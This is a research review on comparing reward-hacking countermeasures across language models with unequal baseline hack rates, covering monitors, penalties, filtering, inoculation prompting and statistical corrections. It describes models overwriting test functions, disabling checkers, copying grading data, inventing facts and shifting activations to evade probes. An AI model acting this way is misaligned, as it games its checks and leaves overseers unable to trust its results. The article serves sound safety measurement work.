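# Comparing the effects of reward-hacking countermeasures across models with different baseline hack rates

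## Hack rates, countermeasures and the problem of unequal baselines

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in a task's scoring instead of by doing the task as intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use this stage heavily for coding and reasoning, where an automatic check, such as running tests on the code, can replace a human judge. Where a model can pass the check without doing the task as intended, training often teaches it to do so. Researchers have proposed a range of countermeasures and want to know whether these work better or worse as models grow. This is hard to tell from the published results because the models being compared usually hacked at quite different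 rates before anyone applied a countermeasure.

### How a model learns to rewrite its own tests

*Steering RL Training*, a write-up of experiments on Qwen3-4B, has about the clearest example of a flaw that a model can use to earn reward without solving the problem. Qwen3-4B is an open-weight model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and the usual measure of its size). The model is given medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and writes solutions in Python. The environment then calls a function named run_tests(), which holds the test cases, and rewards solutions that pass. But the model's own code can replace this function by defining another with the same name, which can be a single line that returns without checking anything. A specific trick like this is called an exploit. The function's name appears in the prompt,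 but there is no hint that the model could redefine it.

Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, it hacked in about 79% of them. The same training with the flaw removed left the rate at about zero.

The training algorithm can raise the hack rate from 0.09% to 79% because it reinforces even rare exploits. It samples sixteen answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group average, then makes above-average answers more probable and below-average answers less so. At the initial rate of 0.09%, only about one group in seventy would include even an attempt to hack (computed, treating attempts as independent). But on a problem that the model cannot solve, a single answer that overwrites the tests gets the full reward while the other fifteen fail, and the update raises the probability of everything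 in that answer, including the overwriting. Later groups then contain the exploit slightly more often, so it is reinforced more often and the effect compounds. Qwen3-4B's hacks outnumbered its correct solutions within 80 to 100 steps.

A model's ability to solve tasks without hacking can decline as it learns to hack. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete test suite and scored it separately on the complete one. The pass rate on the incomplete suite rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

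### The main countermeasures

A countermeasure is a change to training, prompt or environment intended to lower the rate of hacking. Many countermeasures rely on a monitor, which may be a program, a second language model or a probe that reads the model's internal activations. Training can then either reduce the reward for answers the monitor flags (a penalty) or exclude them from the training update (filtering). In *Steering RL Training*, with a monitor that was always right, the penalty held hacking at about 0%, while under filtering it rose to 0.9%. This is probably because filtering removed the hacks but kept correct answers that also overwrote the tests, so overwriting kept becoming more common.

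Filtering can also happen before reinforcement learning starts. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment from an arithmetic puzzle and let models edit both the problem file (solution.py) and the checker file (test.py). They first fine-tuned their models on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in about 1.2% of them. When they removed those examples before fine-tuning, hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

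Prompts are easier to implement. The most obvious one forbids tampering with the tests. Inoculation prompting instead tells the model to use the exploit during training, then removes that instruction at test time, in the hope that the model has learned to link the exploit to the instruction and will stop using it. Some methods require no retraining and act only when the model is in use. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) combines a written policy with a channel for reporting problems, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) adjusts the model's internal activations as it works.

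Finally, developers can close the loophole. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tools, first in an ordinary environment and then in one with protected files, stricter output checks and less file access. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and task success barely changed. Closing loopholes only helps with those that somebody has noticed. Beigi and colleagues took a model that had already learned to hack, patched two of its three known exploits and kept training. After 60 more steps, the model was using the remaining exploit in 49% to 61% of its answers, depending on which one they had left open.

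### One countermeasure, two baselines

The hack rate is the share of a model's attempts, on a stated set of tasks, that count as reward hacking. The baseline hack rate is the same model's hack rate under the same conditions without the countermeasure. If *b* is the baseline and *t* is the rate with the countermeasure, the absolute reduction is *b* − *t*, in percentage points, and the relative reduction is (*b* − *t*)/*b*. For the hardened environment, Thaman reports an absolute reduction of 5.7 points and a relative reduction of 87.7%.

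For one before-and-after pair the two figures describe the same change and cannot disagree. With two models they can. Here is an invented case, with the reductions computed from the rates:

| Model | Baseline | With countermeasure | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4% | 2% | 2 points | 50% |
| Large | 60% | 36% | 24 points | 40% |

By percentage points the countermeasure did twelve times as much for the large model. By relative reduction it did somewhat less. Neither figure is a mistake. The disagreement is over what "the same effect" on the large model would have been: taking off two points, as in the small model, would have left it at 58%, and halving the rate would have left it at 30%. The actual 36% beats the first standard easily and misses the second. Note also that the small model never had 24 points to lose. (The odds ratio, which compares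 the odds of hacking, is a third candidate.)

The same reversal appears in published results. Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with increasing penalties for hacking and then tested it on two outside sets of coding problems. As the penalty grew, the hack rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset. Computed from these rates, the absolute drop was larger on HumanEval (23 points against 11), but the relative drop was larger on LeetCodeDataset (79% against 61%). Model size cannot explain the reversal, because both results come from a single model. If the results had come from a large model and a small one, a reader could have concluded that the countermeasure strengthens with scale or that it weakens, depending on the measure used.

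### Why baselines differ

A small model may have a low hack rate because it fails to find the exploit. Khalifa and colleagues put eight models through reinforcement learning in Countdown-Code, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the rest on the o4-mini solutions, including the cheating examples, and trained them again. Llama3.2-3B still hacked less than 20% of the time, but this rose to about 80% when the researchers increased the share of cheating examples to between 5% and 20%. Much of the earlier low rate was therefore probably due to the model not having learned the exploit. Demonstrations may also make a model more willing to cheat, however, so the experiment does not fully separate ability from willingness. Khalifa and colleagues also point out that a model that fails every visible test has a hack rate of zero if all its attempts count, which is no evidence that it is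 safe. Discovery ability, meaning how often a model can find a working exploit whether or not it would use it unprompted, needs to be measured separately.

A strong model can also have a low baseline because it solves the task honestly and doesn't need the exploit. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of coding problems, plots hack rates against solve rates and finds that hacking generally falls as solving improves, but notes that stronger models may still hack on harder problems. Thaman's results suggest that they may. He made his tasks harder without changing the available exploits, and the hack rate rose in all 13 models. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the second increase was too small to be significant on its own.

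The definition of a hack adds to this problem. *Steering RL Training* counts an answer that overwrites run_tests() as a hack only if it also fails the real tests. A further 14% of the trained model's answers overwrote run_tests() but were correct, so the model tampered about 93% of the time. If a stronger model tampered just as often but solved half of the problems anyway, its hack rate would be a little under 47% (computed).

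Post-training, the work that developers do on a model after its initial training on text, also changes the baseline hack rate, even between models of the same size. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture, initial training and size (671 billion parameters). V3's post-training was mainly fine-tuning on examples, while R1-Zero's was reinforcement learning. In Thaman's tests, V3 hacked 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. Because the whole post-training pipeline differs between them, Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association but does not attribute the difference to reinforcement learning alone. The cause hardly matters for comparisons across scale, since either way two models of identical size had hack rates that differed by a factor of 23 (computed).

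These explanations matter for interpreting a countermeasure's effect as well as a baseline. A penalty cannot lower the hack rate of a model that never finds the exploit, and in a model that solves nearly every problem honestly, its effect will be visible only on the hardest problems.

### From small models to large ones

Unequal baselines matter mostly because researchers often cannot test countermeasures on the models that developers deploy. *Steering RL Training* deliberately used a small model, Qwen3-4B, so that other researchers could repeat the work more easily. One run took about three hours on four H200 processors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* use the same model and add environments for medical chat, where the model can earn reward by flattery. DeepSeek-R1-Zero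 has nearly 170 times as many parameters. Anyone who wants to apply these results to a model of that size needs some idea of how the effect changes with model size, and will be tempted to estimate it by comparing whatever results exist.

Results for inoculation prompting are hard to compare across models. In *Steering RL Training*, it gave Qwen3-4B modest protection that varied a lot between runs, while Khalifa and colleagues found that it nearly eliminated test-time hacking in the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This difference is not clearly due to model size, because the experiments differed in other ways too. The larger model had seen cheating examples before its reinforcement learning, and the smaller one had not. The larger model's untreated hack rate was about 96%, compared with about 79% for the smaller one. The tasks and prompts were also different.

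Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, decline for this kind of reason to infer any general effect of scale from the hack rates of different models. Such rates do not isolate scale from training, prompting, architecture or the mix of tasks. They ask that a report on reward hacking state:

- the unit of analysis
- the model's opportunity to inspect the tests or scoring code
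- the number of independent runs
- the rule for judging what counts as an exploit
- whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed

Each item can change a hack rate, or what one can conclude from it, even if the model stays the same. The unit of analysis matters because Thaman scores single steps in one part of his benchmark and whole chains of up to seven tasks in another. A model that hacked independently in 2% of steps would hack at least once in about 13% of seven-step chains (computed). Opportunity also varies, since Countdown-Code gives the model the entire checker and *Steering RL Training* reveals only a function's name. Averages can hide differences between runs. In one penalty experiment in *Steering RL Training*, with a monitor that was right 90% of the time, hacking averaged 15% over three runs, but only one of them had learned to hack. The judging rule explains the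 difference between 79% and 93% in the overwriting example. Closing the loophole can show whether the behaviour depended on one particular flaw. An o3 run in Thaman's benchmark copied its answers from a folder of grading data, and the same agent solved the task honestly once the folder was gone.

Ulurmak and Kurban also want absolute rates printed beside any relative multiplier, so that "23 times as much hacking" appears with the 0.6% and the 13.9%. They also object to pooling distinct mechanisms into one rate, which may be their most useful point for comparing countermeasures. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time, almost always by disabling the check in test.py. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked 60.7% of the time by changing the target number in solution.py to one it could reach, and never modified test.py. Making test.py read-only would block the larger model's exploit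 but not the smaller model's, and on a chart of hack rates the countermeasure would seem to work better on larger models.

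## Choosing the reference runs and counting hacks

The measured effect of a countermeasure depends on the choice of reference run and on what counts as a hack. Either choice can make the same countermeasure look better in one model than in another.

### Three runs to compare with

Suppose a developer has trained a model in an environment with a loophole, used a penalty to discourage hacking, and measured the hack rate at the end. There are three runs to set beside it:

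- **The starting model**, before any reinforcement learning. This comparison shows whether the model now hacks more than it did at the outset.
- **The untreated run**, with the same training and the same loophole but no countermeasure. Its hack rate is the baseline, and the comparison shows how much hacking the countermeasure prevented.
- **The no-loophole run**, with the same training after someone has fixed the flaw. This comparison shows how far the treated model is from one that never had anything to exploit.

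In the test-overwriting environment of *Steering RL Training*, either the starting model or the no-loophole run can serve as the target, because Qwen3-4B hacked about 0% of the time in both cases.

That does not hold in every environment. The same group's follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, includes one where the starting model and the no-loophole run give different reference points. The model writes one-paragraph biographies and earns reward for accuracy, detail and quality. The loophole is a doubled weight on detail, which the model exploits by inventing facts. Before training, a checker found support in Wikipedia for 23% of the model's claims. This rose to 49% in the no-loophole run and fell to 11% in the untreated run. The best countermeasure, a penalty from a language model acting as judge, resulted in 32%. The treated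 model is more accurate than the starting model, but about a third less accurate than the model from the no-loophole run. The paper counts a biography as a hack only if it has a lot of detail and under 20% of its claims have support, and by that count the countermeasure suppressed hacking completely.

A no-loophole run requires an extra training run for every seed, and it is impossible if nobody knows how to fix the flaw. The only fallback is then the starting model, which is a poor reference when ordinary training would have changed the behaviour anyway, as it did with the biographies.

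### The share of trained-in hacking removed

The untreated and no-loophole runs can be combined into one measure. If *u* is the hack rate in the untreated run, *t* the rate in the treated run and *n* the rate in the no-loophole run, then

normalized effect = (*u* − *t*) / (*u* − *n*).

The denominator is the hacking the loophole added, and the numerator is the part of it the countermeasure removed. A value of 1 means the treated model hacks no more than the no-loophole model. Zero means the countermeasure had no effect, and a negative value means it increased hacking.

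When *n* is zero, the normalized effect equals the relative reduction. The two differ when some of the behaviour would occur even without the loophole. In an invented example, a model flatters the user 40% of the time in the untreated run and 18% of the time in both the treated and the no-loophole runs. The relative reduction is 55%, but the normalized effect is 100%. The follow-up paper has a real case in its medical chat environment, where the model gets partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Qwen3-4B already did this some of the time before training. The best countermeasures lowered the rate by 22 to 23 points, to the level of the no-loophole run, leaving no trained-in hacking to remove.

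The normalized effect becomes useless when the untreated model barely hacks. With rates of 3% untreated, 2% treated and 1% without the loophole, the effect is 50%. If sampling error had put the untreated rate at 2%, the effect would have been 0%, and at 4% it would have been 67% (computed). A reasonable rule is to report the three rates instead of the normalized effect whenever the confidence interval for *u* − *n* includes zero.

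Some models will break this rule much more often than others. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack these problems very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. When hacking develops that slowly, an untreated run contains very little of it for any countermeasure to remove. EleutherAI has decided to continue with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, which pick up a general tendency to hack much more readily.

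### Results on Qwen3-4B

*Steering RL Training* used three seeds for each countermeasure. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, here mainly the order of the problems. In most runs, hacking either never took hold or reached a rate of 40% to 60%.

The results depended heavily on the monitor and on how training used it. When a probe with about 80% accuracy triggered a penalty, hacking stayed at 0% in all three runs. The probe did better than the artificial monitor with 90% accuracy, with which one run hacked. When the probe was used as a filter instead, one run hacked. Two of three runs hacked when the filter was a judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right only about half the time during training. Across all monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four filtering runs and one penalty run.

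The follow-up paper used ten seeds and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. All of its untreated runs hacked, as did most runs with a penalty from a probe or from a Qwen3-235B judge, which seems to contradict the earlier success with a probe. The likely reason is that the earlier probe was trained on hacks from the same environment, while the new one was trained only on unrelated examples of deception and flattery. When the researchers trained another probe on hacks from three of their own runs, it again suppressed hacking.

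Filtering with a perfect monitor also looks worse in the larger follow-up experiment, where four of the ten runs broke out. In the earlier experiment, the hack rate was 0.9%, which is too low for any of the three runs to have broken out. The follow-up's longer training may have contributed, but chance alone could explain the difference. If each run has a 40% chance of breaking out, all three runs would stay clean about 22% of the time (computed).

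The rewards in this environment also show why one penalty can work on one model and fail on another. An answer earns 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid code, and a flagged answer loses 3.0. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns about 1.25 if the model solves 35% of the problems, roughly its solve rate when hacking began. At a solve rate of 20%, an honest attempt would also earn 0.8, and below that hacking would earn more (computed). A more capable model may therefore respond better to the same penalty only because its honest attempts earn more.

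Easier problems also reduced hacking. All untreated runs hacked on the standard set, which the starting model solved 20% of the time, but only 60% hacked on a set it solved 49% of the time. The treated and untreated runs have to use the same problems, or a difference in difficulty will look like an effect of the countermeasure.

The headline claim for the improved countermeasures in medical chat and biographies calls for caution. The abstract in the ICML 2026 listing of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that they reduced hacking across seeds from 70–100% to 0%. The later full text claims reductions to before-training levels, and only for some interventions. This description is better because zero was never the natural target in medical chat, and the best probe-based countermeasure for biographies lowered hacking by only 9 points.

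### Why the training run is the unit

All the responses from a trained model share one training history, so a model that happened to learn the exploit will use it in thousands of responses, while one that didn't will use it in almost none. Testing the same model on another thousand problems makes the estimate of its hack rate more precise. But it doesn't help estimate how often the training recipe produces a model that hacks, which is what we need to know to evaluate a training-time countermeasure.

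Analyzing responses as if they were independent can make a hack rate look far more precise than it is. Suppose ten treated runs give 1,000 responses each, four of the runs hack 50% of the time, and the other six never hack. The average hack rate is 20%. The standard error is 0.4 percentage points if the 10,000 responses are assumed to be independent, but 8.2 points, about twenty times larger, if each run counts as one data point. A comparison between two models that uses the smaller figure will find a "significant" difference nearly every time.

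*Steering RL Training* has a subtler version of this problem. Its significance test averages thirty scores for each problem, ten from each of three seeds, and then compares conditions across problems. A low p-value from this test is good evidence that the same three trained models would differ from the reference on new problems, but much weaker evidence that three new training runs would. The paper does stress how much the runs varied, and the follow-up paper's main outcome is the share of runs that hacked. A run counts toward this share if hacks outnumber correct answers at some point in training, or if the model's answers degenerate.

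Three runs per condition are too few for most purposes. Even if all three untreated runs hack and no treated run does, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10 (computed). Ten runs are enough to detect large effects. If four of ten runs hack with perfect-monitor filtering and all ten hack without it, the p-value is about 0.01. But the 95% interval for the share of filtered runs that would hack is still 12% to 74%, and if a larger model had two hacking runs out of ten instead of four, the p-value for the difference between the models would be 0.63 (all computed).

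Repeated runs need to differ only in the seed. *SimHack* (2026), a study of how to predict hacking before training, has ten seeds per model for one loophole. For test overwriting, it has 31 settings that differ in learning rate, problem order and so on. The spread among those 31 mixes chance with the effects of the settings, so it can't be used as a measure of variation between seeds.

A countermeasure should also be tested on seeds that were not used to build it. In the follow-up, the model's internal activations did not shift to evade the probe in repeats of the three runs that had supplied the probe's training data, but they shifted substantially on seven new seeds.

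Some countermeasures, such as a changed prompt, act only when the model is in use, so there is no training run to repeat. The natural unit of analysis is then the task, with repeated attempts at the same task grouped together.

### Attempted and successful hacks

The untreated Qwen3-4B has a baseline hack rate of about 79% counting only successful hacks, or about 93% counting every attempt to overwrite run_tests(). The second figure also includes correct answers, which didn't need the overwrite, and answers that fail even the model's own fake tests.

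The counting rule also affects how well a countermeasure seems to work. In the follow-up paper's example run with a perfect filter, the attempts that the filter left in grew to make up most of the remaining answers, and then hacking broke out. Someone counting every overwritten test would have seen the behaviour spreading, but a count of successful hacks alone would have shown little wrong until late in the run.

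Attempts are usually the better main measure for comparing models, because whether an attempt counts as a successful hack depends on the model's coding ability, which has little to do with the countermeasure. A weak model may botch its fake tests, and a strong one may solve the problem anyway. But attempts can be harder to identify. *Steering RL Training* also tried loopholes in which the prompt supplied a test function and told the model to return it with the answer. The model sometimes left the function out, and it was unclear whether this was a hack or a mistake. Publishing the count for every category lets readers apply either rule.

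It is also safer to report hacks as a share of all attempts than as a share of rewarded attempts. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents on a mixture of tasks, describes models that recovered the reference solution from places such as leftover build folders and package caches. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts at one set of coding tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned reward. The second figure would fall if the model solved more tasks honestly, even if it copied just as often. Larger models generally do solve more tasks, so the rate among rewarded attempts can fall with scale for reasons unrelated to hacking.

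### When the detector makes mistakes

Test overwriting is easy to count because a program can run the real tests. For most kinds of hacking, researchers have to rely on an imperfect detector, often a language model. Let *s* be the detector's sensitivity, the share of actual hacks it flags, and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of honest responses it flags. If the true hack rate is *p*, the detector flags a share *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of all responses.

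The table shows what a fairly good detector, with 90% sensitivity and 2% false positives, would report for a countermeasure that removes three quarters of the hacking in two invented models (computed):

| Baseline | True rates | True reduction | Observed rates | Observed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% to 0.5% | 75% | 3.8% to 2.4% | 35% |
| High | 60% to 15% | 75% | 54.8% to 15.2% | 72% |

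The countermeasure is equally good in both models, but it appears twice as good in the one that hacks more because false positives add nearly two points to both of the low rates. No countermeasure can remove these false positives. If the larger model has the higher baseline, detector error alone will make the countermeasure appear to improve with scale.

When *s* and *f* are known, one can reverse the distortion:

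*p* = (observed − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form. It requires a detector better than chance, meaning *s* is larger than *f*. It recovers the true rates exactly from the observed rates in the table.

The normalized effect doesn't need the correction if the detector has the same error rates in all three runs. The false positives cancel in each subtraction, and the factor *s* − *f* cancels in the division. With a low baseline and a true no-loophole rate of zero, the observed rates are 3.76%, 2.44% and 2.00%, which give (3.76 − 2.44)/(3.76 − 2.00), or 75% (computed). This is a good reason to include a no-loophole run, although the small denominator is still a problem.

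In practice *s* and *f* are estimated from a sample of responses that people have labelled, and the error in these estimates matters a great deal at low hack rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, most of which comes from *f* when hack rates are low. Suppose the 2% comes from 10 false alarms among 500 honest responses. The 95% interval for *f* is then about 1.1% to 3.6%. An observed rate of 2.4% lies inside it, so the true hack rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.5% (computed, holding everything else fixed). Labelling more honest responses would narrow this range, but labelling more hacks would barely change it.

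A detector that misses most hacks causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that a flagged rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate, based on judges of agents that carry out transactions, where sensitivity was around 20%. The correction cannot fix this, because dividing by a small *s* − *f* magnifies every error. On a labelled set of medical chats in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, the Qwen3-235B monitor flagged 14% of the hacks and 3% of the other responses. Correcting a hack rate estimated with this monitor would multiply the sampling error about ninefold (computed). The paper itself counts these hacks by comparing each response with a physician's answer.

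Error rates measured on one set of responses may also be wrong for another. In the follow-up, a probe's threshold was set to give 10% false positives on the probe's validation data, but it gave 40% on the coding problems. Error rates can also differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models judge two other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's *s* − *f* was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. He found that applying one model's error rates to both could reverse the sign of the estimated difference between them and give a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. A comparison across scale therefore needs a labelled sample from every model.

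The detector's accuracy also needs to be measured separately on the treated and untreated runs, because training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it. In one of the follow-up's runs, a probe penalty prevented hacking throughout, but the share of a fixed set of hacks that the probe caught fell from 89% to 48%. If researchers had also used this probe to count hacks, the treated model's measured hack rate would have been 46% lower than that of an untreated model with the same true rate (calculated from these figures, ignoring false positives). Counting hacks with a different detector only partly solves this. When models trained against the Qwen3-235B judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

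The final interval should reflect both the detector's errors and the variation between runs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, resampled whole papers 10,000 times, drew new values of sensitivity and specificity (1 − *f*) each time, and applied the correction to each resample. The same procedure could be used for a training-time countermeasure by resampling whole training runs instead of papers. Three runs allow only ten distinct resamples (computed), so this procedure also needs more seeds.

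## Measuring whether a model can find the exploit

A model may have a low hack rate because it cannot find an exploit or because it seldom needs one. Even when the hack rate is accurate, telling these cases apart requires measuring how well the model can find exploits.

### Three factors in one hack rate

A successful hack requires that the model did not solve the task honestly, that it found a working exploit, and that it used the exploit. The hack rate is therefore a product of three shares:

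hack rate = share of attempts not solved honestly × share of those in which the model finds an exploit × share of those in which it uses the exploit.

The second factor is discovery ability and the third is exploit use. Multiplying the factors gives an exact result only when each share is calculated from the attempts left over from the previous step. Using averages from separate experiments gives an approximation, which is poor if the model cannot exploit the same problems it cannot solve.

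Larger models usually solve more tasks, which lowers the first factor, and probably find more exploits, which raises the second. Exploit use can move either way, depending on post-training. In this invented example, all three models use half of the exploits they find (hack rates computed):

| Model | Not solved honestly | Exploit found | Exploit used | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 10% | 50% | 4% |
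| Medium | 30% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Large | 10% | 95% | 50% | 4.8% |

The hack rate rises and then falls with model size, although the models are equally willing to hack. The small and large models have nearly the same baseline for opposite reasons. If the tasks were too hard for any model to solve but the same exploits were available, the small model would hack 5% of the time and the large one 47.5% (computed).

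Benchmarks give conflicting results on whether stronger models hack more, and the split explains some of the conflict. *SpecBench* (2026) tests coding agents on long tasks and compares their scores on visible and held-out tests. The gap between the two scores is smaller for models that do better on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Nearly all the models do well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones also pass more of the held-out tests, so the first factor drives the trend. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered coding tasks so that no honest solution could pass, and stronger models generally cheated more. That trend did not hold when Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran newer models on one part of *ImpossibleBench*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for the stronger Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for the weaker Haiku 5.5.

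### Asking the model to hack

The most direct way to measure whether a model can find an exploit is to tell the untreated model to look for one and count how often it succeeds. The difference between this rate and the unprompted hack rate gives some idea of how readily the model uses exploits it can find.

EleutherAI measured whether models from two families could find exploits. It first fine-tuned each model on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested it on 13 other types. Every problem description contained a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without the request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of problems, and Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

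If we take the 35% as discovery ability, GPT-OSS used about 70% of the exploits it could find and Qwen less than 15% (computed). The models differed in what they did without being asked, although the unprompted rates alone would suggest that Qwen was much worse at finding exploits. Qwen, which hacked less, is also the larger model. However well it works, a warning against hacking could lower GPT-OSS's hack rate by up to 25 percentage points and Qwen's by less than 5.

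The main weakness of this method is that it also measures obedience. A model trained against cheating may refuse the request or put little effort into the search, and the method will then underestimate its ability to find exploits. The request can also make the estimate too high because it reveals that there is something to find, and a model that would never have looked for a flaw may find one easily when asked.

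The success count also needs checking, because weak tests can pass honest but buggy solutions. Such solutions accounted for much of Qwen 3 4B's high pass rate on problems where the flaw was inadequate test coverage. EleutherAI also found many of them in its reinforcement learning runs. Weak models write more buggy code, so counting these passes as exploits overstates discovery ability most in small models.

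Some models rarely find a working exploit even when asked to and given plenty of information. In the model card for *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, EleutherAI (2026) reports that the ordinary Qwen3-8B, when told to hack and given a description of the flawed checker, produced a working exploit in 0.9% of attempts and an honest solution in 15.3%. A version trained on about 73,000 documents about reward hacking, including nearly 3,000 about this environment's exploits, produced a working exploit in 2.1%. Most of its exploits were of the same three types that the ordinary model produced, so the documents mainly made existing exploits more frequent. The extra training also cut the honest solve rate to 7.9%, but that drop explains little of the difference in exploit rates. Among attempts without an honest solution, the exploit rate was 2.3% for the version with extra training and 1.1% for the ordinary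 model (computed).

### Repeated attempts and hints

Low success rates per attempt can hide the fact that a model is able to exploit many different problems occasionally. Reinforcement learning needs only an occasional success to reinforce. A more relevant measure for training is therefore the share of problems on which the model finds at least one working exploit in *k* attempts, known as pass@k. If *c* of *n* attempts at a problem succeed, the standard estimate for that problem is

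pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Averaging over problems gives the model's score.

The result depends heavily on *k*. If Qwen3-8B's 0.9% success rate were the same on every problem, it would find an exploit on 13% of problems in 16 attempts and on 44% in 64 attempts (computed). All models in a comparison therefore need the same number of attempts and the same temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At temperature 0, a model gives essentially the same answer every time, so 64 attempts add little to the first. Temperature can also change hack rates by different amounts in different models. When Khalifa and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, hacking fell by 11 points in their trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but by less than one point in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

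Another problem with pass@k is that it counts accidents. In a separate study of rare exploits, EleutherAI gradually fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and sampled up to 64 answers per problem at several checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, about 10,000 attempts contained only two exploits. At a later checkpoint with 56 exploits, the model's reasoning for 62.5% of them contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". Once exploits had become frequent, this fell to 16.7%. The early successes looked like ordinary attempts that happened to get past the checker. Such accidents matter for training, since the reward is the same whatever the reasoning was, but they are poor evidence that a model could find the exploit on purpose.

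Sampling also reveals little about exploits that have not appeared. For four types of exploit, the model had no successes until at least the 25th training step, yet by step 228 it used them in 44% of attempts. EleutherAI tried to estimate such rare rates with less computation by starting the model's reasoning with a few words from a copy trained to hack, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. At the first checkpoint, this method gave an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, compared with about 3 in 10,000 from plain sampling. The words taken from the copy were reasoning about exploits, but most early exploits did not come from such reasoning. The trend in these estimates did predict which exploits would become common, though mainly by distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that were not.

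Hints make rare exploits easier to measure. An evaluator can start with no hint, then reveal the name of the checking function, then its code, and finally a worked example of the exploit, recording how much help each model needs. This gives a finer comparison between weak models than a single test that all of them fail. But a model may interpret a hint as permission to use the exploit, and a model that copies a worked example has shown only that it can carry out an exploit, not that it can find one. The hints therefore have to be identical for every model, and the results are most useful when reported separately for each hint level.

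In EleutherAI's first set of experiments, fine-tuning on exploits mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. There were exceptions, including one type of exploit that Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B could find only after fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on data with 1.2% cheating examples before reinforcement learning. Llama3.1-8B's hack rate still stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, unlike that of every other model of 7 to 8 billion parameters in the experiment. It may have failed to learn the exploit, or learned it and not used it. Asking the model directly to hack could have helped show which.

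### Asking the model to explain a flaw

Beigi and colleagues measured something closer to whether a model understands an exploit. They collected solutions that passed at least 80% of an incomplete test suite but scored under 10% on the complete one. They showed the model a task with one of these solutions and asked, in separate questions, whether the solution was correct, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and whether there was a concrete way for it to pass while failing the task. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of solutions for which all three answers scored at least 4.

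They then compared models after training all of them with the same flawed reward and training budget:

| Model | Probe score | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.10 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.78 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.82 | 48% |

The smallest model rarely hacked and could barely explain the exploits, which suggests that its low baseline hack rate reflects a lack of ability. Base models (those without instruction tuning) from three families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, scored between 0.60 and 0.65 and hacked 45% to 50% of the time. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score but hacked no more often than these base models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training partly suppressed its use of exploits it understood.

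The rise between 7 and 14 billion parameters is less clear evidence that size has an effect. The 7B score in the table equals that of the base model, while the instruction-tuned 7B model scored 0.74. The 14B figures match those of the instruction-tuned model in the main experiment. Much of the rise may therefore come from instruction tuning.

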